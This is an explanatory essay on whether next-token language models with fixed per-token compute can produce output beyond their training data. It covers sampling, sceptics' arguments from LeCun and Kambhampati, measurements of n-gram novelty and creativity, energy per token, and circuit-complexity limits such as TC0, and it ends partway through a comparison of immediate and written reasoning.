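# Can a next-token predictor with fixed compute per token produce anything beyond its training data?

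## The claim and how a next-token predictor works

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Each prediction takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, whether the model is finishing a greeting or answering a research question. Some people conclude that a language model cannot produce anything beyond the text it learned from, and well-known computer scientists have defended parts of this claim. Whether it is true affects what we should expect from these systems in science and mathematics.

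### From text to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. When a user types a question, software splits it into tokens and passes them to a neural network. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. A single run from input text to scores is called a forward pass. A typical transformer, the network design behind most current models, makes one forward pass per output token, as *Transformers Energized* notes.

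The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every result lies above zero and all of them add up to one. Before that step the software may divide the scores by a setting called the temperature, T. For a token i with score zᵢ:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

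Suppose that the text so far is "The kettle is" and that the vocabulary has only four tokens. With invented scores, the probabilities come out like this:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 3 | 86.7% | 66.2% | 48.6% |
| hot | 2 | 11.7% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| singing | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 17.9% |
| purple | −2 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 4.0% |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A low temperature setting concentrates the draws on the most likely token, while a high one spreads them out. If the draw yields "singing", the software appends it and the network runs again on "The kettle is singing". This time a full stop might get 60%. The chance of drawing "singing" and then a full stop would then be 0.09 × 0.6, or about 5%. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end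 of the text.

Always choosing the most likely token would be simpler, but it tends to produce poor text. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*, describe the failure as a run of repetitive, high-probability tokens that takes the meaning out of a text. Common remedies include temperature; top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens; and nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. At T = 1, a top-k setting of two and a nucleus setting of 90% would each leave only "boiling" and "hot" in the example. Without such a cut-off, every token remains possible, and "The kettle is purple" will appear about once in 220 draws, whether or not anyone has ever written it.

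Multiplying the probabilities step by step, as in the kettle example, works for a text of any length:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product of p(xₜ | x before t) over all positions t. The equation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for every probability distribution over texts. Writing one token at a time therefore does not by itself restrict which texts a model can favour. A restriction can only come from what the network is able to compute for each factor.

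Language models predict one token at a time because this takes less computation than scoring whole texts at once. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two approaches. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a ten-token text needs ten softmaxes over 50,000 scores each, or half a million scores in all. Normalising over every possible ten-token text would take about 10⁴⁷ scores.

Training uses the same probabilities. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which start out random. For each position in the training text, the network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that the text really has there. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over all positions:

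loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x before t)

The example model's loss on the last word is 0.41 if the training text reads "The kettle is boiling" and 2.41 if it reads "The kettle is singing". The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun (2024) put that collection at about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

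### The argument in premises

The case against novelty takes its starting points from this machinery:

1. Training fits the model to the text it was given.
2. Every token gets the same computation, however hard the question.
3. Producing something new takes extra work, which a fixed budget cannot supply.

Therefore the model's outputs stay within its training data.

People sometimes express the point about equal computation in terms of energy, since arithmetic uses electricity. A University of Illinois (2026) lecture roughly estimates that the largest new models use ten joules per word. These models have about a trillion parameters and do about one multiplication per parameter for each word, and a new high-end chip does about 100 billion multiplications per joule. The estimate doesn't depend on what the word is or how hard it was to find.

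The list combines two independent arguments. The argument from data is that the loss rewards a model only for matching existing text, so its output must be that text or a rearrangement of it. The argument from computation is that a hard problem takes many steps and the model has a fixed number of them, so it cannot solve the problem. A search engine that spends an hour on a query instead of a second still returns only pages that exist, so if a language model merely looks things up, extra computation will not help it produce anything new. A pocket calculator's circuit does the same amount of work for every pair of eight-digit numbers, yet it gives correct products that nobody has ever written down. A system with fixed computation can therefore produce new and correct output, as long as the task fits within that limit. The argument from computation succeeds only if the results people care about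 do not fit.

The fixed-compute argument shows that a model can fail to answer hard questions correctly, not that its output must come from its training data. A model that runs out of steps halfway through a long multiplication will usually print a wrong number, and that number may well appear nowhere in the training data. How much of the claim is true depends on what counts as new, and in particular on whether a new output must also be correct.

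The compute used for an answer grows with the answer's length, because each token requires another forward pass and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. Fixed compute per token therefore means fixed total compute for a question only if the length of the answer is also fixed.

### Who holds which part

LeCun is the best-known defender of the point about computation. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and now chairs the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The Harvard slides list "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" among the faults of language models. He explained this in an interview the same month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that anyone can work out in advance how much computation an answer will receive by multiplying the size of the network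 by the number of tokens in the answer. The result is the same whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible for any procedure to settle, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. In July 2025, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he gave the example of a model that must answer yes or no, which has only one token's worth of computation however much thought the question needs.

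The yes-or-no case is the strongest version of the remark, because it closes the gap between token and answer. It is also a narrow one, and LeCun's own multiplication shows why: once the answer may be longer, the computation grows in proportion. He accepts this. On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025 he described written reasoning as a way to make a model produce more tokens than it needs, so that it spends more computation on the question. This works "to some extent", in his view, but is very limited and falls short of real reasoning. (A separate argument of his, that small errors accumulate over a long answer, concerns reliability more than novelty.)

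LeCun also makes the claim about data, but for different reasons. In the same podcast he said that language models retrieve, or produce answers that conform to the statistics of their training text, and that "in their purest form" they cannot invent new things. He had argued earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that the remaining variety is too great to cover, so the system ends up as something close to a giant lookup table. This argument depends on the assumption that a model does well only near its training examples, which is the point in dispute. That assumption has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be settled from the loss function alone.

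Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, has given the most careful statement of the data side of the claim. He calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model guesses each word from the few words before it, by counting how often they occurred together. By this reckoning GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati describes what such a system does as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word and cannot guarantee that it will reproduce a text from its training data.

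His evidence comes from a planning puzzle called Blocks World, in which the solver must restack coloured blocks one at a time. His group disguised the puzzle by giving its actions and objects misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up", without changing the logic. If a model worked from the stated rules, the new names should make little difference. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, without a worked example, solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of 600 disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus fell from 356 to none. The names don't affect conventional planning software. Kambhampati's slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024) describe a preliminary study in which all five human participants, who were offered a cash bonus for success, solved the disguised problem they received.

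The collapse is strong evidence that those models relied on familiar wording. But they all predate training for long written reasoning, so these early 2024 scores are no guide to current systems. Even if the approximate retrieval thesis is correct, it is weaker than the claim that outputs stay within the training data. Kambhampati grants that a model mixes and matches its material into completions that are "novel" (his quotation marks), and he attributes both its creativity and its false statements to this mixing. He also rates its ability to generate ideas very highly, but denies that it can guarantee they are correct. He proposes letting the model suggest plans and having a separate, reliable program check each one.

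Kambhampati goes further than LeCun on computation. He and his colleagues write that a system that takes constant time to produce the next token "cannot possibly be doing ...". Their test is to ask a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, and to request a yes or a no. This problem is semi-decidable: a program can eventually confirm every true "yes", but it will run forever in some cases where the answer is "no". The model replies as quickly as it would to any other question, so its reply cannot come from a general procedure for settling such questions. The reply may still be correct, and the test does not show whether it was in the training data. Kambhampati and his colleagues answer the objection that a model could write out its reasoning first by saying that this changes the prompt or the training. That is true, but it limits their conclusion to models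 that answer at once.

Neither man derives the full claim from the full list of premises. The sweeping conclusion is more of a popular view. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* calls the "next-token predictor" outlook incredibly common on social media and among academics, and describes its core as the idea that a model interpolates between the texts it has seen. Sean Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, describes the sceptics' case similarly and rejects it. He argues that people also get their ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so if depending on earlier material ruled out new ideas for models, it would rule them out for people too. His argument refutes the inference from "recombination" alone to "nothing new", but it leaves open whether models recombine as well as people do.

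### What the label leaves out

"Next-token predictor" accurately describes how a model writes, but it no longer fully describes how developers train one. Next-token training produces a base model, and developers now put most models through reinforcement learning before releasing them. In this stage the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss scores from people who rate the answers and from computers that run programs or check mathematical proofs. Either way, the model learns partly from its own output, so the first premise, that training fits the model to the text it was given, describes only part of the process. Most deployed models also reason at length in writing before they answer, often for thousands of tokens, and each token adds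 a forward pass.

Defenders of the label reply that these are extra layers on a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this exchange a confusion of levels. He argues that a human brain predicts the next piece of sensory input in the same sense that a language model predicts the next token, and nobody treats that as a description of what people can think. The comparison shows that the name of a training task is poor evidence about the abilities that training produces, though it does not show that models and brains have similar abilities.

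LeCun draws the boundary differently, excluding systems that search. He told Manyika, "There's no search in a pure LLM", and he calls systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, a discovery by a model with a checker attached would not refute his claim, but the claim then covers only a model that writes a single answer with nothing to test it against.

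## What counts as novel, and how it is measured

Definitions of novelty range from very weak to very strict. Under the weakest, called string novelty, an output is new if its exact sequence of tokens does not occur in the training data. Even nonsense can meet this standard. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, give the example "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram", which does not appear in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens.

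Valid novelty also requires the output to be correct or well formed by a stated rule. Suppose developers removed every proof that there are infinitely many primes from a model's training data, and the model then wrote a correct one. The proof would be valid and absent from the training data. But Euclid published such a proof about 2,300 years ago, so nobody would learn anything from it.

Novelty to the world means a valid result that nobody had recorded before, and it can be quite trivial. The pocket calculator's products of eight-digit numbers usually qualify, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ different pairs, some 270 times the number of tokens in a collection of 15 trillion. Yet they need only the ordinary rules of arithmetic. (With results that people care about, someone also has to check whether they were already in print.)

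Conceptual novelty requires a new concept or new axioms, not just new consequences of old ones. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians replaced Euclid's assumption about parallel lines with a different one and obtained geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees. This result contradicts Euclid's axioms, so nobody could have deduced it from them.

In *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden sorted creativity by how an idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted set of rules, such as a new theorem from old axioms. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Conceptual novelty corresponds to transformational creativity, while combination and exploration can each lead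 to valid novelty or novelty to the world. String novelty needs no creativity, since random typing produces it. When Kambhampati says that models mix and match their material, he describes something close to combinational creativity, which Boden counted as a real kind.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to one mind from ideas that are new in history. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, similarly distinguishes novelty relative to a whole culture from novelty relative to one author's or system's earlier output. For a language model, the training data corresponds to earlier experience. The proof about prime numbers would be new to the model even though people already knew it.

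### Why new strings are unavoidable

For string novelty, a model can go beyond its training data. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model's support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero, includes every text that the vocabulary can spell.

Cut-offs such as top-k sampling exclude some texts but leave many new ones. If the software keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, a model can write 40²⁰, or about 10³², different texts of 20 tokens. A collection of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different passages of that length, so nearly all of the texts the model can write are missing from it.

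The weakness of the support argument is that it says nothing about how often anything happens. A network with random parameters, before any training, has the same support as the best model in the world. To find out whether new strings are common, we need a limit on the chance of a repeat, and Merrill and colleagues derive one in three steps:

1. A training corpus C with |C| tokens contains at most |C| different passages of n tokens.
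2. Suppose that no next token ever has a probability above q. The chance of writing any particular passage of n tokens is then at most qⁿ.
3. The chance of writing one of the passages in the corpus is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is |C| × qⁿ.

With ℓ standing for −ln q, the result is:

p(novel) ≥ 1 − |C| · exp(−nℓ)

Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, half as large again as the one in LeCun's lecture, and suppose that no next token is ever likelier than 1 in 8:

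| Length of passage | Highest possible chance of a repeat |
|---|---|
| 14 tokens | no limit |
| 15 tokens | 43% |
| 20 tokens | 1 in 77,000 |
| 25 tokens | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Each extra token divides the limit by eight, so a corpus eight times as large would shift these figures by only one token.

The assumption about q fails for real text. After "the United States of", the word "America" is almost certain, as is the end of a long word or the next line of a famous speech. If a model has memorised a passage, every token in it may have a probability close to one, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Merrill and colleagues therefore allow some tokens to be completely certain and require only that a fixed share r of all tokens stay uncertain. Only the uncertain tokens then reduce the chance of a repeat, so the exponent becomes −rnℓ. If half the tokens in the example above are certain, a passage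 must be 40 tokens long, not 20, before the bound falls to 1 in 77,000.

They assume that 90% of tokens in their own corpus of 334 billion are uncertain and that none of these has a probability above about 29%. They conclude that nearly all passages of 23 tokens or more should be new. The last line of their derivation mistakenly adds the logarithm of r to the exponent instead of multiplying by r. With the correct exponent, the guarantee reaches 99% at 28 tokens, which makes little difference to the argument.

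The same bound holds for a human writer, or anything else that chooses among several plausible next words, so it isn't evidence that a model is original. We can use it to estimate how much repetition to expect by chance. Repetition well above that level suggests copying.

### How much models repeat

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues made the first systematic count in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), using a set of tests called RAVEN. They studied three small networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on 7.7 billion words from the web. They gave each model 1,000 openings from texts outside its training data. The model continued each opening for about 1,000 words, picking every word from the 40 most likely. The researchers then compared these continuations with the human-written originals.

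The models repeated short phrases more often than people did, but repeated phrases longer than six words less often. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2 to 3% of two-word phrases were new, compared with 6% in the human text, and 17 to 22% of three-word phrases were new, compared with 31%.

For one of the Wikipedia models, 74% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, so the model was not simply putting new words into old sentence patterns. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "IKEA-ness", but it sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such copying comes from texts that occur many times in the training data. The Wikipedia training data, for example, has 159 articles about a single annual rowing race, and it contains 56 copies of a 100-word passage that all three Wikipedia models reproduced.

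Later training corpora were too large for RAVEN's simple search. Merrill and colleagues built Rusty-DAWG, an index that finds the longest match in a corpus for each point in a text, in time that does not grow with the size of the corpus. They indexed the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for matches to text from the eight Pythia models trained on it, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

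Choosing human text for comparison proved difficult. The Pile comes with a set of documents held back from training, but a quarter of the sampled ones shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with the training data, probably because the collection contains duplicates. The researchers therefore turned to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. The largest model compared with them as follows:

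| Length of phrase | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia was more original than people in short phrases and less original in long ones, the reverse of the RAVEN pattern. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and corpora may explain the difference. Differences in method may also contribute. RAVEN sampled from only the 40 most likely words at each step, and both studies found that narrower sampling makes text less original. RAVEN also took its human text from the same collection as the training text, so duplicates could have made people look less original in long phrases. When Merrill and colleagues compared Pythia's text with held-back documents from the Pile, Pythia looked more original than people at every phrase length.

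Larger models copied more. At an average point in the text, the longest match with the training data grew from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human writing. Much of the copied text was software licences and standard lines of code, which occur tens of thousands of times in the Pile. The settings used to generate text mattered even more than model size. Lowering the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, reduced the share of new ten-token phrases from 93% to 69%. Beam search, which tracks several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, led to the most copying. With eight continuations, the model produced one document containing 408 consecutive tokens from the training data.

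Even at temperature zero, most ten-token phrases were new. These counts come from models that are small by current standards. Researchers can make such counts only when developers publish the training data, and the leading companies do not publish theirs.

### Scoring originality and quality together

Gibberish scores well on a count of new phrases, so later researchers have combined the count with a score for quality. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean, 2oq / (o + q), where o is originality, the share of phrases absent from the training data, and q is quality, both between zero and one. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5.

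They gave Pythia and OLMo, another family of models with public training data, 250 prompts in each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with household objects. GPT-4o graded the quality. The base models scored below the reference answers on average in all three tasks, often mainly because of lower quality. On the household problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.52 for five-token originality, fairly close to the references' 0.60, but only 0.46 for quality, against their 0.91. A version of the same model trained further to follow instructions did much better on poetry, with a combined score of 0.59 compared with 0.36 for the reference lines. The references are not a purely human standard, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories.

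Raising the temperature at first improved the combined score, because the models used rarer wording, but raising it further lowered the score as the text became incoherent. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, found the same trade-off in newer models with seven to eight billion parameters. Doubling the temperature raised their novelty score by 36.5% and cut quality by 56.1%. Of the ten methods they compared, only min-p sampling improved quality on the prompts and answers with the rarest wording. It drops tokens that are far less likely than the most likely one, and it made the text less novel overall. In Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments, larger models and further training raised the combined score more reliably than any change of settings or prompt. The usual advice to turn up the temperature for creative work therefore has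 limited support, because a higher temperature makes unusual outputs more frequent without making the model better at producing good ones.

A language model usually grades the quality half of these scores, and its taste can differ from people's. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings for 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, without telling the raters which was which. Human raters gave the two groups nearly the same average for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. A language model acting as judge gave every machine-written story a 5. Padmakumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades against human ones and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.62, which are high enough for comparing averages but leave much room for error on a single text.

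Counting rare phrases is no better as a measure of creativity. The Creativity Index, a score that rises as a text shares fewer passages with a large reference collection, correlated at only 0.07 with the human creativity ratings in Tutone and colleagues' study. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages from the *New Yorker* and machine-written passages on the same subjects, and to mark whether each expression made sense, fitted its context and felt original. Of the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91% failed at least one of these tests. One that failed was GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the expressions that the writers did find creative had more common wording than average.

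The writers also judged expressions from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 to be creative less often than human ones, with roughly half the odds. This part of the study used only five passages from each model, and newer models have since replaced both. The result is still more relevant than any count of new strings, because it measures how often a model's new wording is also good.

### What exact matching misses

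Exact matching can miss copied text that has been slightly changed. If a model reproduces a memorised page but changes every fifth word, every five-word phrase on the page contains a change, so the page could score as completely original. Merrill and colleagues accept that their figures are probably an upper limit on originality of meaning, because a paraphrase repeats meaning without repeating the words. Averages can also hide memorised passages. Although 99% of Pythia-12B's 100-token phrases were new, its longest copied run was 376 tokens.

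Some newer methods try to compare content. *GENIE* (2026) compares the answers to questions about a story's features, such as plot, setting and perspective, with the answers for 3,404 other stories. In the paper's tests, paraphrasing a story did not significantly change its score, but changing a single feature did. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a similar test that compares sentences with books from Project Gutenberg. Lightly reworded sentences should still count as old, and radically changed ones as new.

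Borrowed structure is harder to detect, because two stories can share a plot without sharing a phrase. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares the underlying narratives of model-written stories, and cites earlier work in which models overused certain story arcs. It also reports that earlier studies reached different results on wording. One put professional authors 66.2% above language models on a measure of new phrases, while another put some models above the average person. The choice of reference text may explain part of such differences. Padmakumar and colleagues compared outputs with each model's own training data and found that instruction training made the outputs more original. An earlier study that compared outputs with general web text found the opposite.

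None of these content measures can yet show whether a model has gone beyond its training data. *GENIE*'s reference stories all come from other language models, so a high score means that a story differs from what models usually write. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes NoveltyBench as a test that collects ten answers to the same prompt and counts how many are really different. This count measures diversity, which McCoy and colleagues distinguish from novelty. A model could score well by copying ten different training texts, and it could score badly if it repeated one original sentence ten times.

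### From possible to probable

New strings are easy to produce, so they are weak evidence for either side of the debate. The serious disagreement is about probability. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long. An untrained model that gives equal chances to 50,000 tokens has a 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ chance of writing it. A trained model that gives the right token a 99% chance at every step writes it about once in 23,000 attempts. Both models give the proof a nonzero probability, and it may not appear in any training data, but only the trained model could produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

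Real proofs can take many forms, so the true odds are better than these. The example also assumes that the model has learned enough to make each right step likely, which sceptics doubt for problems unlike those in the training data. Counting unfamiliar phrases can't settle whether they are right, because that requires tasks where experimenters know which answers are valid and which of those the model has already seen. For results that people would value, it also requires someone who can recognise a good answer.

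## How constant the compute per token is, and what one pass cannot compute

A model's chance of writing a correct new answer depends partly on what its network can compute in one forward pass. The premise that every token gets the same computation is nearly right. The compute per token doesn't depend on how hard the question is, but it grows with the length of the text before the token.

### What one token costs

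Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the products. Each active parameter, meaning each one used for the token, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

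The remaining cost comes from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token, the network multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score for that token's relevance. It then adds up a second set of lists from the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those with high scores. If the lists have d entries in total (the model's width), each of these two steps takes about 2d operations per earlier token. With L layers and a context of n tokens:

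operations per token ≈ 2N + 4 × L × n × d

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the formula gives:

| Context | Parameters | Attention | Added by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 140 billion | 3 billion | 2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 140 billion | 26 billion | 19% |
| 131,072 tokens | 140 billion | 344 billion | 245% |

LeCun's method of multiplying the size of the network by the number of tokens captures the first term and leaves out the second. For short texts this makes little difference, but at the longest context in the table a token costs about three and a half times as much as the parameters alone would suggest. (Some newer designs make attention over long texts cheaper, so the second term varies between models.)

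The formula doesn't depend on what the text is about, but speculative decoding, a common technique, uses slightly more compute on text that is hard to predict. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the text is hard to predict, the large model rejects more of the drafted tokens, so more work is wasted. The extra work doesn't improve the answer, because the standard method leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged.

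### Energy

People who put the argument in terms of energy treat electricity as a measure of how much thinking a model can do. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a typical ChatGPT question used about 0.3 watt-hours, or roughly 1,050 joules. The estimate assumes a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. It also assumes 100 billion active parameters and chips running at 10% of their top speed, which comes to 2.1 joules per token. OpenAI had not published the relevant figures, and Epoch AI thought other reasonable assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

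This figure depends heavily on the length of the text. In one collection of real conversations, answers averaged about half the assumed 500 tokens. Answering even a trivial question about a 100,000-token input would take almost 40 watt-hours.

Physics sets a minimum for the energy used in computing. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 200 billion operations behind a GPT-4o token erased 1,000 bits, a generous allowance, the minimum would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷ joules per token. Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used per token is more than three million times higher.

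Better hardware could therefore do the same forward pass with far less energy and produce the same probabilities. Landauer's limit also applies equally to old and new text, so a new sentence need not take more energy than a quotation. Energy use limits how many tokens a company can afford to produce, but we can learn very little from it about what one pass can compute.

### Serial depth and the class TC0

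The more important limit is serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. A thousand people can count a city's votes much faster than one person because they can work side by side, but they would be no faster at a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. A transformer does billions of operations per token, but most happen side by side within a layer, and only the layers run one after another. In the 80-layer example, a longer context adds hundreds of billions of operations, but the model still has 80 layers.

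Computer scientists study this kind of limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review what researchers have learned about transformers from circuits. The central class of problems, TC0, contains those that circuits of the same fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Any gate except NOT may have any number of inputs.

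A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces the network with a circuit:

1. Fix the number of layers, and let the numbers inside the network have a length in bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
2. Build a small circuit for each operation in a layer. Multiplying or dividing such short numbers takes a fixed depth. Attention also has to average over all n tokens, and majority gates can do this at a fixed depth because they can count.
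3. Connect the circuits of each layer to those of the next. If one layer needs depth c, then L layers need depth L × c, which does not depend on the length of the input.

The result depends on how precise the network's numbers are. If their length in bits is fixed, the network falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. The proof no longer works with unlimited precision, but real hardware doesn't have that. The result also assumes that the model writes little or nothing before its answer, since enough written steps can take it beyond TC0.

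### A task that probably does not fit

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Each instruction in a list is either "swap", which exchanges the first two cups, or "rotate", which moves the last cup to the front. The task is to give the cups' final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap | B A C D E |
| rotate | E B A C D |
| swap | B E A C D |
| rotate | D B E A C |

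Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation, and the task is to compose a long list of them. It needs no knowledge and hardly any memory, since seven bits are enough to record which of the 120 possible orders is the current one. The task is difficult because each instruction acts on the result of the one before. Rotating first and then swapping would have given A E B C D after two steps, not E B A C D.

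Some lists allow a shortcut. If every instruction is "rotate", we can count them all at once and keep the remainder after dividing by five. More complicated shortcuts of fixed depth exist for any list of rearrangements of four cups or fewer, but nobody has found one for five cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that a fixed-depth shortcut for five cups would give us one for every problem in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the five cups through lists of every length.

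Nobody has proved this belief. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out the much more extreme possibility that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. When researchers write that transformers "cannot" compose permutations in one pass, they usually rely on the unproven belief.

The cups are still a better test than Kambhampati's question about first-order logic, which no other machine can answer either, because a few lines of ordinary code can follow the cups through a list of any length.

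The theory doesn't predict the length at which a real network will fail. A circuit can combine the first two instructions into a single rearrangement while also combining the third with the fourth, and so on. Each round halves the list, so a thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. An 80-layer network may be able to process quite a long list if training happens to find this method.

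Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a transformer with a given number of layers fails at a certain chain of dependent steps once the input is long enough. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that, for the theorem to apply to a 28-layer model with seven billion parameters, the input would have to be about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens long, far more than any physical text could contain. We therefore need experiments to find the practical limits.

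### Addition and multiplication do fit

Fixed depth allows transformers to compute multi-digit addition, although *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says it does not. Schools teach us to carry from right to left, one column at a time, but a circuit can find all the carries at once. A column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to ten or more and the digits in every column in between add up to nine.

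In 4,857 + 5,143 = 10,000, the last column adds up to ten and each of the other three adds up to nine, so every column to the left of the last receives a carry. A circuit can work out the carries into all the columns at the same time, rather than one after another. This needs only AND, OR and NOT gates at a fixed depth, so addition is even in the smaller class AC0. Long multiplication produces one row of digits for each digit of the second number, and majority gates can add up all the rows at a fixed depth, so multiplication is in TC0.

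A particular transformer may not be able to do a task just because the task is in TC0. But Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve everything in TC0 if their width can grow with input length. The remark by Yuan and colleagues is more plausible as a claim about training. They cite experiments in which transformers trained on arithmetic failed on problems with more steps than the training examples. Such a transformer may have enough layers for the right method but not have learned it.

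### What models manage without written steps

Kurtulush compared immediate answers with written reasoning in three open models from 2024. For most tests, the immediate answers could be no longer than 32 tokens, or 64 for the harder mathematics, which left little room for working. With written reasoning, the models had up to 2,048 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest model scored 39.9% with immediate answers and 93.8% with written reasoning. The gap widened with the number of calculations in the solution:

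| Calculations needed | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

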